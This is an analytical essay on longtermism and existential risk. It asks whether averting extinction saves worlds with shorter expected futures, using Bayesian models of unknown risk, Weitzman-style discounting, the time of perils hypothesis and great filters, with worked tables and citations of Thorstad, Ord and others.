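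The effect on the covariance depends on whether the worlds that will spread are also safer today. Suppose they are. In the example with constant value, let every century after this one be worth a hundred times the present century in the safe type, because its people have settled many places. The value of a 10% cut rises from 0.1v to about 5v, so the link between population and safety does make the effort more valuable. But the usual product rises from 5.6v to about 558v. Because the extra people all live in the type where there is the least risk to cut, the covariance goes from about −5v to about −497v, and the overstatement grows from 56 times to about 110, close to the limit that the odds rule sets.

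The cap of one century changes in the same way. In each type, the cut can't be worth more than this century's risk times the value of surviving, and that value now includes the larger population. The average is therefore limited to about 50v instead of v. A settled future raises the cap by much less than it raises the expected value of the future, which goes up about a hundredfold.

Now suppose that the worlds where humanity will spread are no safer today than the others. Everyone still lives on one planet, so settlement can't yet have protected anyone. If the risk this century is 10% whether or not humanity later spreads, an effort to reduce it removes the same amount of risk in both cases, and the covariance is zero however much the futures differ. The saved worlds are then as likely as any other surviving worlds to become large and safe, and the usual product is correct. So for saved worlds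 to be worse than average, the worlds where humanity goes on to spread must have lower risk this century as well as later.

More people might also make the world more dangerous. A commenter on Thorstad's post argues that extinction should become harder as the population grows, since every person has to die, but adds that this reverses if any one person can destroy everyone. Another thinks weapons may cross astronomical distances more easily than trust can develop across them. If one type of world has ten times the population of another and ten times the constant risk, the two have the same continuation value, because the larger population lasts a tenth as long. An effort would remove more risk in the crowded world, but the future it saved would be just as valuable, so the covariance would again be zero.

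## Does surviving a long time show that a world is safe?

In the earlier example, the risk is either 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, with equal credence in each. The true risk never changes, but the risk we should expect falls for as long as humanity survives. The expected risk for the present century is 10.05%. If humanity survives ten centuries, credence in the dangerous type drops to about 10%, because a dangerous world would probably have ended by then. The expected risk for the next century is then about 2%. After fifty centuries, it is barely above 0.1%.

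This might seem to rescue the product argument, because if dangerous worlds end early, almost all the worlds that survive into the distant future are safe, and averting extinction now would give us a chance of reaching that future.

### Expected risk can fall while the true risk stays the same

A commenter in the forum discussion of Muñoz Morán's report proposed a simple model of this effect. The risk of extinction per century, r, is constant but unknown, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of extinction is then 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second if humanity survives the first, and 1/4 in the third if it survives the second. The chance of surviving n centuries is the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all values of r, which is 1/(n + 1).

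Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives these numbers. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes Laplace's version, in which we draw balls from an urn containing an unknown share of black ones and put each ball back. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). Here each draw represents a century and a black ball represents extinction.

The contents of Laplace's urn never change, and we only learn more about them. Ord therefore distinguishes evidence that something is robust from a cause that makes it more robust. For example, a radioactive atom of an unknown isotope doesn't become more stable over time, but the longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last. As a world survives longer, the risk we should expect can fall while the true risk rises. Ord shows that this happens if the risk grows as a fixed power of time and we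 are uncertain enough about its scale, but not if it grows exponentially.

The commenter chose the uniform prior for convenience, and it implies a 50% chance of extinction this century, three times Ord's estimate of one in six. The result also depends on which centuries we count as draws. After humanity has survived many centuries, the model gives it a chance of about 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least Y times as long again. The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed the same formula as a general rule for using something's present age to predict how much longer it will last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that the usual derivations of Gott's rule are flawed, and that we should use it only for phenomena with no identifiable time scales. Human survival has at least one, since nobody could build a nuclear weapon before the 1940s. The thousands of centuries before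 that are evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, but only weak evidence about the dangers people have created since.

### The same mathematics in discounting

Economists found this effect when they asked how to value costs and benefits centuries away. A discount factor is the present value of a dollar received at a later date. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) showed that because we don't know what interest rates will be in the distant future, we should average the discount factors across scenarios, not the interest rates. As the date gets further away, scenarios with high rates come to contribute almost nothing to the average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest rate we think possible.

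Ord points out that the same mathematics applies to uncertain extinction risk, with the chance of survival replacing the discount factor. In the example with two types, compounding the average risk of 10.05% gives a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty centuries, while averaging the two chances of survival gives 47.6%. The possibility that we live in a dangerous world roughly halves our chance of lasting that long, but this halving doesn't compound over the centuries.

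*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, applies the point to the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. That gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand years. The post calls the first figure plausible but the second much too low. A constant rate would be appropriate only if we were sure of the rate. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, another forum post, something like Weitzman's conclusion is widely accepted, although people still dispute why and when it holds.

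Biologists reached a similar result when studying delayed rewards. An animal that stores food may lose it before eating it, so a delayed reward is worth less than an immediate one. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, notes that a known and constant chance of loss would make the value of a reward fall exponentially with delay. Uncertainty about the chance of loss can explain why people in experiments instead behave as if that chance falls as the delay grows. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes Sozou's result that averaging over possible rates of loss can make the value of a reward after a delay t proportional to 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. The commenter's model of extinction is the case in which k is 1 and t is the number of centuries.

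A curve of this kind falls so slowly that the expected length of the future is infinite. With the uniform prior, it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … centuries, a sum that grows without limit. Climate economics has a similar problem. In the model of *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting*, even an infinitesimal probability that the discount rate is close to zero makes the expected harm from warming approach infinity.

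In his averaging, Weitzman assumes that the uncertainty in an investment's payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world, and he notes in a footnote that the mathematics is more complicated otherwise. An effort to prevent extinction violates this assumption if it removes more risk in more dangerous worlds. The product argument leaves out this covariance.

### A rescue is evidence of danger

As before, unaided survival makes low values of r more credible, and a rescue makes high values more credible. In terms of Laplace's urn, a saved world has drawn a black ball but survived. The table compares the two cases for a uniform prior, where the saved worlds are those that a proportional cut saves. The figures in this part do not come from a published source.

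| | Ordinary surviving world | Saved world |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk next century | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Chance of surviving n more centuries | 2/(n + 2) | 2/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] |
| Chance of surviving 100 more centuries | about 2% | about 0.02% |
| Expected future, counting the present century | infinite | 2 centuries |

An ordinary surviving world is n + 1 times as likely as a saved one to last another n centuries. This ratio grows with n, so the two kinds of world differ most in the distant future, which is what makes the expected number of future centuries infinite for ordinary surviving worlds. For saved worlds, the chance of lasting n centuries falls fast enough to keep that number finite. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, as it is at any constant risk, but the product argument would make it infinitely valuable.

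Suppose instead that the effort removes one percentage point of risk, or all of the risk if there is less than a point. The saved-world mean is then about 5.6 centuries. It is higher because the effort no longer does more in the most dangerous worlds. It is still finite because the effort can remove very little risk in the safest ones. If the most it could remove were one chance in a million, the mean would rise only to about 15 centuries. Forgetting that an effort can't remove more risk than there is would give an infinite answer here too.

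A saved world looks safer the longer it survives. After n more centuries, its expected risk for the next century is 2/(n + 3), which falls towards zero but is always twice the figure for an ordinary surviving world. Weitzman's effect therefore applies to saved worlds too, but it adds little to their average future because so few of them last long enough to benefit.

People seldom know whether an effort to prevent catastrophe made the difference, and the more it reduced the risk, the less they can learn from surviving about the danger they would face without it. If they halve the risk and survive, they should assign a probability of 1/3 to the effort having saved them. If the effort then ends, the expected risk next century is 4/9, compared with 1/3 if nobody had made any effort. If they had removed the risk completely, they would learn nothing from surviving, and the expected risk once the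 effort ended would still be 1/2.

The figure of two centuries comes from a very pessimistic prior. If every value of r between 0 and 10% were equally likely, the average risk would be 5% and the mean future of saved worlds would be 20 centuries. The expected future of ordinary surviving worlds would still be infinite, so the product argument would fail just as badly.

### A few causes or a bottomless urn

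So far, we have assumed that the true risk is constant. Sittler argues that this is implausible if a small number of causes, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, account for most of the risk. A civilisation that survived another thousand centuries would have compelling evidence that it had neutralised those causes, since otherwise it would probably have died out. Sittler concludes that only a falling risk makes sense in that case, even if the causes are extremely dangerous today and humanity will probably not survive them.

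Long survival could also mean that the causes were never as dangerous as they looked. For ordinary surviving worlds, which explanation is right matters little, because either one implies a low risk from then on. But if humanity would have died out in a pandemic without some particular effort, that world was not safe all along, and it can have a long future only if something later makes pandemics less dangerous.

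The alternative is what Sittler calls the "bottomless urn". Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, in which white balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black one would probably end civilisation. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet. If the urn is bottomless, there are always new technologies to discover, so learning to live with earlier ones doesn't protect us from the next, and the risk may never fall.

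Sittler uses this to answer Beckstead, who wanted to allow at least a 1% chance of surviving a billion years. That means surviving ten million centuries in a row, and even a risk of one in a million per century would make this "virtually impossible" (the chance is about 1 in 22,000). Sittler thinks a very low probability no longer seems overconfident once we see how many separate things have to go right.

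The reply works if we know the risk, because the chance of surviving each century is then independent of the others. If we don't know the risk, each century survived is evidence that it is low. A world that has already lasted five million centuries is almost certainly very safe and will probably last five million more, so a small credence in a very low risk is enough to reach Beckstead's 1%. A bottomless urn is also compatible with a long future. If the risk were one in a million per century, humanity could expect to last a million centuries. The length of the future depends on how common the black balls are, and since nobody knows, each white ball is some evidence that they are rare.

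White balls would be much weaker evidence if the urn were unevenly mixed. Sittler suggests that every civilisation might eventually reach a region with many black balls, for example by inventing weapons that favour attack so heavily that its destruction is certain. The urn might also run out if the number of important technologies to discover is limited. This is one reason people give for expecting a real fall in risk, but surviving until then could still be unlikely. If 500 of the remaining technologies each carry an independent 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all is about 0.7%.

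### Does risk have a floor?

By default, Muñoz Morán's model assumes an annual risk of 0.01% that persists after the present danger has passed. The commenter who proposed the uniform prior was objecting to this assumption. It implies a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years, which the commenter thought was close to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. It also implies that a civilisation two million years past its most dangerous period is as likely to die out next year as one that has only just come through it. More generally, the commenter argued that a constant risk of 1/n per year gives absurd results over periods much longer than n years.

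Muñoz Morán largely agreed, accepting that risk is unlikely to stay constant over long eras, welcoming models in which it decays, and allowing that a much lower floor might be more realistic. But Muñoz Morán also noted that the default gives a 99% chance of surviving each century, and that risk could rise as well as fall over the coming millennia. Another participant had found people sharply divided on whether long survival should lower our estimate of the risk. Some thought it almost trivially obvious that it should, and others thought the idea insane.

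A contributor to the discussion of *The discount rate is not zero* suggested that attacks by hostile AI systems might keep the risk of extinction at 1% to 5% per century, even if the world has an AI system that reliably serves human interests. That is at least as high as Muñoz Morán's default, which works out to about 1% per century.

The objection is strongest against certainty that the risk has a particular minimum above zero. Ord shows that if we are certain of such a minimum, expected risk eventually stops falling, and the chance of survival shrinks exponentially from then on. Someone can believe that the risk will never be zero without accepting this conclusion. In the uniform model, the possible risks are all above zero but include values arbitrarily close to it, so expected risk keeps falling for as long as humanity survives.

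A floor on the risk greatly changes the expected future of ordinary surviving worlds but hardly changes that of saved ones. Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be anywhere between the floor and 100%. The expected future of a surviving world is then about 7 centuries if the floor is 1%, about 26 centuries if it is one in a million, and infinite if there is no floor. The expected future of a saved world under a proportional cut is about two centuries in all three cases. The dispute over the floor matters much more if the danger is temporary, because saved worlds could then reach the floor too.

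### If survival was always unlikely

The less likely survival is, the more we would learn from it. Someone who thinks that a new technology will almost certainly cause extinction this century should expect the surviving worlds to be strange ones. Perhaps a war or a collapse destroyed the knowledge needed to build the technology, or governments reacted far more sensibly than anyone had predicted, or the technology turned out not to work. These worlds would have very different prospects. A collapse might only postpone the danger until people recovered the lost knowledge, while a technology that doesn't work was never a danger at all. The average future of the survivors is therefore hard to estimate, since it depends on which strange explanation is most likely. (Survival could also come down to luck in a single event, in which case the surviving world might be ordinary in every other way.)

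The worlds that a proportional cut saves have the same mix of types as the worlds that die out, because both the cut and the chance of extinction are proportional to the risk r. Suppose we give 90% credence to an extinction risk of 99% this century and 10% credence to a risk of 10%. If humanity survives unaided, credence in the safer type rises from 10% to 91%. If a proportional cut saves humanity, that credence falls to about 1%. A pessimist estimating the value of a rescue should therefore picture a world much like the one they believe they live in, with extinction narrowly avoided and the same dangers still present.

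A proportional cut is less plausible when several dangers could each cause extinction. If there are five such dangers, removing one helps only in worlds that escape the other four. If those four are severe, the worlds that escape them are also unusual, and may resemble the worlds that survive unaided more than the ones that die out.

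## How does the answer change if the danger is temporary?

So far, we have mostly assumed that a world that narrowly escapes extinction faces the same risk in every later century. If the time of perils hypothesis is true, the danger passes, and a rescued world that lasts until then can expect a very long future. The value of a rescue then depends on how long the danger lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

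### Getting through a dangerous period

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad extends the constant-risk model to temporary danger. The risk is r in each of N dangerous centuries, starting with the present one, and then falls permanently to a much lower level. V_SAFE is the expected value of the future as of the start of the safe era. If the later risk is 0.1% per century, V_SAFE is 999v.

An effort that cuts only this century's risk, by a fraction f, averts extinction with probability fr. The rescued world completes the present century, completes the next with probability 1 − r, completes the one after with probability (1 − r)², and so on to the last dangerous century. Those centuries are worth v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ]/r in total. To reach the safe era, the world has to survive N − 1 more dangerous centuries, so the safe era adds (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_SAFE. Multiplying both amounts by fr gives the value of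 the effort:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V_SAFE

The first term is always less than fv, the value of the cut if the risk never fell. Any large value must come from the second term, which Thorstad calls the "crucial factor". His table gives the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
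| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The value for N = 2 and a later risk of 0.01% is 160 centuries, though the paper's text mistakenly gives the later risk as 0.1%. Each extra dangerous century multiplies the second term by 0.8, so ten extra centuries roughly cancel out a tenfold drop in the later risk. Thorstad concludes that the cut in risk can have astronomical value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

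A higher risk can now make a proportional cut more valuable. The second term is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. With a higher r, the cut removes more risk, but survivors are less likely to get through the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The slope of this expression is (1 − r)ᴺ⁻²(1 − Nr), which is positive when r is below 1/N and negative above it, so the term peaks at r = 1/N. The peak is at 50% for two dangerous centuries, 20% for five and 10% for ten. If the danger lasts only for this century, the cut is always worth more when the risk is higher.

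In Sittler's example, the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Halving this century's risk adds about 19.5 centuries to the expected length of civilisation, compared with half a century if the risk stayed at 10%. The example happens to use the initial risk at which this gain is largest. By Thorstad's formula, the gain would be about 4.6 centuries if the risk in the ten dangerous centuries were 1%, about 14 if it were 20%, and only about one if it were 50%.

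Thorstad illustrates the importance of N with two cases. In one, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but if you survive, you will probably have a long and happy life. In the other, the 20% daily risk lasts all year. It makes sense to try hard to survive the weekend, since you have a 64% chance even without any effort. But your chance of surviving the year is less than one in 10³⁵, so you would do better to enjoy the time you have. Thorstad thinks a long time of perils would put humanity closer to the second case.

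The comparison is less bleak if precautions last. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting the risk by a tenth, to 18%, in all ten centuries raises the chance of reaching the safe era from 10.7% to 13.7%. This is worth about 30v, eleven times as much as the same cut in the first century alone. If the danger lasted fifty centuries, cutting the risk by a tenth throughout would still leave humanity with only about one chance in 20,000 of reaching safety.

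Even a brief effort to reduce risk can be worth a lot if the risk will soon fall anyway. Muñoz Morán considers a risk of 0.22% a year for a century, followed by 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for just five years is then worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now, compared with about two and a half years if the risk never fell. His calculation stops after 10,000 years, although a civilisation at the lower risk would have a good chance of lasting longer. Without that limit, the same five-year reduction is worth about 45 years.

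### Temporary danger as one possibility among several

Nobody knows whether the danger is temporary, so we have to include worlds where it is as one type. The earlier example had two types, one where the risk is 20% forever and one where it is 0.1% forever. We can add a third, where the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one. The arithmetic here does not come from a published source.

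| | Always dangerous | Always safe | Dangerous this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence today | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Risk this century | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Risk in each later century | 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Continuation value | 5 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
| Credence given survival | 40% | 51% | 9% |
| Credence given a rescue by a proportional cut | 81% | 0.4% | 18% |

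With the third type included, the mean future is about 1,819 centuries for saved worlds and 1,407 for surviving worlds, compared with about 10 and 557 without it. A rescue is still evidence of danger, but a world in danger today may now have an exceptionally long future. The correlation between the risk an effort removes and the value of surviving is now positive, so the usual product underestimates the effort's value instead of overestimating it.

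The next table shows how much this depends on the third type. The other two types split the remaining credence equally. The last two columns give the true value of a 10% cut in this century's risk and the value we would get by multiplying the average drop in risk by the surviving-world mean.

| Third type | Saved-world mean | Surviving-world mean | True value | Usual product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
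| None | 10 centuries | 557 centuries | 0.1v | 5.6v |
| 10% credence, one dangerous century, then 0.01% | 1,819 | 1,407 | 20.1v | 15.5v |
| 1% credence, one dangerous century, then 0.01% | 207 | 642 | 2.1v | 6.5v |
| 10% credence, one dangerous century, then 0.1% | 189 | 597 | 2.1v | 6.6v |
| 10% credence, ten dangerous centuries, then 0.01% | 252 | 628 | 2.8v | 6.9v |

If the third type's danger lasts one century and its later risk is 0.01%, the saved-world mean exceeds the surviving-world mean once credence in the third type reaches about 5%. In the last three rows, the saved-world mean stays lower, but the usual product is only two or three times too high, compared with 56 times when there is no third type.

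The reversal also depends on an odd feature of the example, which is that the world that is dangerous now ends up ten times safer than the one that was safe all along. If we remove this difference by letting the risk in the safe type fall to 0.01% after this century too, the surviving-world mean rises to about 5,955 centuries, while the saved-world mean rises only to about 1,856. Saved worlds then have much shorter futures than average again, but the true value of the 10% cut hardly changes, from 20.1v to 20.5v. Whether the effort is worthwhile therefore depends on how long saved worlds last, and much less on whether other worlds last longer.

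Even when the reversal happens, 81% of the saved worlds are permanently dangerous, and more than half of all saved worlds die out within five centuries after this one. The mean is high because the danger passes in 18% of saved worlds, and their futures are so long that they account for over 99% of the effort's value. So most saved worlds can die soon without the saved-world mean being small. The expected value of an effort depends on that mean rather than on what happens in a typical rescue.

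### Is a modest credence enough?

In the abstract of a 2022 working paper, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". Richard Yetter-Chappell, in *Rule high stakes in, not out*, replies that the hypothesis doesn't need to be probable. Even 1% credence in a view on which the stakes are extremely high makes the expected stakes high, unless the other 99% includes an equally extreme possibility on the other side. On this view, to show that reducing risk has low value, a critic would have to show that the hypothesis deserves almost no credence, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

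This is correct as a point about expected value. With no credence in a temporary danger, the 10% cut can't be worth more than 0.1v. With 1% credence, it is worth 2.1v, or 21 times as much, and each further percentage point adds about 2v. If the later risk were one in a million per century, each point would add about 200v. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities report attributes the one-in-a-million figure to the researcher Carl Shulman.

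But the result then depends almost entirely on that credence. In the example, someone with 10% credence in the third type should value the cut at about 20v, and someone with a credence of one in 10,000 at about 0.12v. People's credences differ by more than this. In a 2022 comment quoted in Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, Shulman thought it more than 50% likely that civilisation would reach a robust state of very low risk.

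Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects to assigning such credences without substantial new evidence. Anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which a captive humanity has to listen to Christmas carols forever. We don't give that 1% credence just because so much would be at stake. He compares the problem to the many gods objection to Pascal's Wager, which is that for any god who would reward belief infinitely, we can imagine another who would punish it. We can choose between such hypotheses only by arguing about how likely they are.

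On the strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis, Thorstad adds, risk is now 10–20% per century, will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low, without exception, for a million years or more. He doubts that this combination of claims obviously deserves a credence near 1%, or even near one in 10¹⁵.

Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works. He also thinks the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils. The two are partly answering different questions. Yetter-Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't settle the matter, and Thorstad is right that the size of the stakes doesn't justify a credence of 1%.

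Weaker versions of the hypothesis deserve more credence than the full combination and keep part of its value. If the risk falls to 0.01% per century for a thousand centuries and then returns to 20% for good, a world saved today can expect about 956 centuries, roughly a tenth of what it could expect if the risk stayed low. The value of a rescue therefore depends on how quickly our credence falls as the safe era gets longer. If we think a safe era ten times as long is ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in length adds the same amount to that value. If our credence falls more slowly, the longest futures account for most of the value, and if it falls faster, the shorter ones do.

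Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* examines a version of the hypothesis in which AI systems that reliably serve human interests end the danger. It lists 18 premises that the case for reducing risk might need, some of them moral, such as totalism. It treats the list as provisional and gives no credences for the premises. If all 18 were necessary and each had a 90% probability given the ones before it, the probability that all were true would be 15%. At 75% each, it would be about 0.6%. In the three-type example, the 10% cut would be worth about 30v at 90% and 1.2v at 75%, so modest disagreements about each premise add up to a large disagreement about the value of the effort. Some of the premises may be unnecessary, however, which would make the probability higher.

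Rethink Priorities accepts that even a 10% chance that the case is sound could make reducing risk far more valuable in expectation than other causes. But it thinks a low credence is reasonable, and that anyone relying on this version alone would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%. Some people reject expected value reasoning when it depends on small chances of enormous gains. Thorstad makes a related point about what he calls "shedding zeroes". Someone who gives small credences to the time of perils, to a huge future population and to a moral theory on which those people count fully has to multiply the value of the effort by each credence, and enough of these reductions can make even an enormous value small.

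### Does believing in safety require overconfidence?

A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* raised a different objection. Someone who gives 10% credence to a very long future must think that, in some possible worlds, the risk in each distant century is almost zero. But assigning a minute probability to extinction in the hundredth century, given that humanity survives until then, seems as overconfident as assigning a minute probability to the time of perils. The commenter later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk doesn't have to fall exponentially. If the risk in the Nth century is about 1/N, the future can still have infinite expected value.

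The answer depends on exactly how fast the risk falls. Suppose the risk is 1/5 this century, 1/6 the next, 1/7 the one after, and so on. A world that survives this century then has an infinite expected future. If the risk instead runs 2/10, 2/11, 2/12 and so on, it also starts at 20% and approaches zero, but the expected future of a surviving world is only ten centuries, counting the present one. By the hundredth century, the risk is about 1% in the first case and 1.8% in the second. It would be very hard to know in advance which path the risk will follow.

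The 1/N decline adds much to the expected future of saved worlds only if the true risk falls. The commenter defended the decline partly by arguing that surviving N centuries is evidence of low risk, but such evidence adds little to that expected future.

### More than one dangerous period

The danger may also return. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "great filter" for a hurdle that a civilisation must clear to last. Rethink Priorities proposes the Great Filters Hypothesis, on which humanity will face one or more periods of unusually high risk, with low risk in between. The time of perils is the case with a single filter. If there are more, later ones might include the death of the sun or an encounter with hostile aliens.

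Rethink Priorities calls the Great Filters Hypothesis more plausible than the time of perils because it is more general. It includes the time of perils as one case, so it must be at least as probable. But the extra probability comes from versions with more filters, in which preventing a catastrophe at the first is usually worth less.

Muñoz Morán estimates the value of cutting the risk by 0.01% of its level when humanity faces one filter or two. If the cut lasts 50 years and every year has the same value, it is worth about 32 days of life for the whole world with one filter and 26 days with two. In his summary, he says a second filter reduces the value by about 25%, but his figures imply 18–19% for cuts that last up to 500 years. If the cut lasts 2,000 years, a second filter raises its value from about 114 days to 140, presumably because the cut also helps humanity through that filter.

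The loss is similar if value grows, although the totals are very different. Under a time of perils, the 50-year cut is worth about six million times as much with cubic growth as with constant value. If the risk never fell, cubic growth would multiply the cut's value by only about 700. Growth adds so much more under a time of perils because humanity has a real chance of reaching the distant centuries where most of the value lies.

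A second filter removes little value here because humanity would probably get through it. If each further filter carried a 20% risk, one would remove about a fifth of the value beyond it, and ten would remove almost nine tenths. The chance of reaching a final safe era is the same whether the dangerous centuries come one after another or thousands of years apart, though spacing them out gives humanity more safe centuries along the way.

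If there is no final safe era, the loss is much larger. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, 0.01% for each of the next 99 centuries, 20% again in the century after that, and so on forever. A rescued world can then expect about 480 centuries, compared with 10,000 if the danger never came back. In the three-type example, replacing the world that has a single dangerous century with this one lowers the saved-world mean from 1,819 centuries to about 95. *Extinction risk and longtermism* otherwise criticizes Thorstad but agrees with him that suppressing risks temporarily isn't enough.

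Later filters can also make the prospects of saved worlds worse than those of other survivors. Suppose that every filter carries a 5% risk if humanity is competent and a 50% risk if it is not, with equal credence in each. If there is only one filter, competent and incompetent worlds have equally long futures once they are past it, so saved worlds have the same prospects as other survivors. If there is a second filter, a world that survived the first without being saved has about an 80% chance of passing it. A world saved by a proportional cut in risk has only about a 54% chance, because it is probably incompetent. If three filters follow the first, the chances of passing all three are about 60% and 19%, respectively.

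## Do the reasons for thinking risk is high now also suggest it will stay high?

A rescued world has a short future if whatever nearly destroyed it is still there. Later risk therefore follows present risk more closely if the two have the same causes.

Thorstad suspects that the reasons for thinking risk is high now also suggest it will stay high. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who think the risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Later technology will probably be far more powerful than ours, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why humanity will soon learn to manage dangerous technology. Thorstad examines three explanations (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and finds none strong enough.

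But technology protects people as well as endangering them. Philip Trammell, who first asked which worlds get saved, has since studied this with the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) notes that vaccines make us less vulnerable to plagues, and that advances in game theory may make us less vulnerable to nuclear war. More powerful technology could increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether threats or protections improve faster.

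### Is a temporary danger a strange thing to expect?

One forum reply to Thorstad compared possible histories of risk before considering any mechanism. Risk may always have been high, it may have recently jumped to a permanently high level, or it may be high only temporarily. The table illustrates these histories using the risk levels from earlier examples.

| History | Risk per century before modern technology | Now | Later | Expected future of a world saved now |
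|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5 centuries |
| Stepped up | 0.01% | 20% | 20% | 5 centuries |
| Temporary | 0.01% | 20% | 0.01% | 10,000 centuries |

Our species is about 300,000 years old. If the risk of extinction had always been 20% per century, its chance of lasting that long would have been less than one in 10²⁹⁰. To believe that the risk was always high, we would have to assume extraordinary luck, or argue that our survival isn't evidence about the risk because only survivors can ask the question. The commenter added that there seem to have been few near misses before 1900. In the other two histories, the risk stepped up either permanently or temporarily, and the commenter saw no reason to find a permanent step much more likely. The commenter thought that without strong arguments for the permanent step, nobody should give temporary danger a credence below 10%.

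Another participant objected that Thorstad doubts a narrower claim, that the danger will be short and the later risk very low. This is true in only some of the histories where risk falls. The participant added that if risk rises steadily, oscillates slowly or makes rare sudden jumps, we should expect present conditions to last. The first commenter admitted overlooking oscillation and conceded that such general considerations might lower the credence to between 10% and 0.1%, though not to one in 100,000.

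The first commenter also argued from dangers to individuals. After an infection or a shooting, a survivor's risk of death usually returns to normal or close to it, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four risk of death period after period. But few people would survive such a risk for long, so we should expect to know few examples. The commenter also asked whether someone who woke from a long sleep in the forty-first century would expect it to be as dangerous as our own. They probably would not, but waking up would show that humanity had survived, which is more likely if the risk fell or was never high.

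The commenter found it hard to think of dangers after which a person's risk drops well below its normal level. But humanity's normal level is already very low. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate, based on past natural disasters and the survival of other mammal species, that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century. A rescued world could therefore have an enormous future even if risk only returned to that level.

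The stepped-up and temporary histories imply the same risk this century, so a rescue gives us no evidence about which is true. If we think they are equally likely today, we should think them equally likely in a saved world, whose expected future is then about 5,000 centuries. If we think the stepped-up history is 99 times as likely as the temporary one, the expected future is about 105 centuries. General comparisons of this kind could support any figure in that range, so we need to look at the particular reasons for expecting risk to fall.

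### Growing wiser

Sagan thought we were in danger because we had become powerful without becoming "commensurately wise", and Ord agrees. Thorstad objects that neither explains what wisdom is, why it should increase sharply, or how it would lower the risk so much. Bostrom imagines an optimist who expects prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad accepts that this may happen, but thinks these trends are too moderate to end the danger.

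In Ord's version, humanity is a single agent that is still very young and may acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity as it grows up. Humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not. Thorstad replies that patient institutions, such as citizens' assemblies for future generations, can have only a limited effect, because voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

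Thorstad also estimates the effect of unity. For a country with 5% of the world's population, uniting everyone would multiply the number of people its government looks after by twenty. For the two largest countries, which each have over 15%, the factor would be less than seven. He therefore expects safety to become at most twenty times as important to the decision-maker, which he considers orders of magnitude too little. If every halving of the risk costs the same, as Ord assumes, the best level of risk to accept is inversely proportional to the stakes, so a twentyfold increase in the stakes would lower it from 20% per century to 1%. Survivors could then expect a hundred centuries instead of five, a large gain but far short of 10,000. Unity might reduce risk more than this calculation suggests, though, because a united humanity would have no rival states to fight a nuclear war.

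If a lack of wisdom causes the danger, needing a rescue is a particularly bad sign, because reckless and divided worlds are the most likely to need one. These worlds also have the most to learn. Ord's comparison with growing up suggests that they will learn, since nearly every child matures, but we have never seen a civilisation do so. The wisdom argument is therefore better at explaining why some worlds were fairly safe all along than at showing that dangerous ones will become safe.

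### Buying more safety

Economists suggest that risk could fall as people get richer, even if they become no wiser. Each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to richer people, and they have more to lose, so they are more willing to pay for safety. Some economists therefore expect pollution to rise with income at first and then fall, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve.

In 2020, Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk may follow the same curve. In his model, some people produce consumption goods, C, and others produce safety, H. The hazard rate, which is the probability of extinction per unit of time, is

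δ = k × Cᵃ / Hᵇ

where k, a and b are positive constants. Suppose that society divides its labour and research between the two sectors in the best possible way. If extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, and doesn't raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, the hazard eventually falls fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Aschenbrenner warns that this can fail. If a larger economy is much more dangerous and research has rapidly diminishing returns, it may be impossible to avoid a catastrophe in the end.

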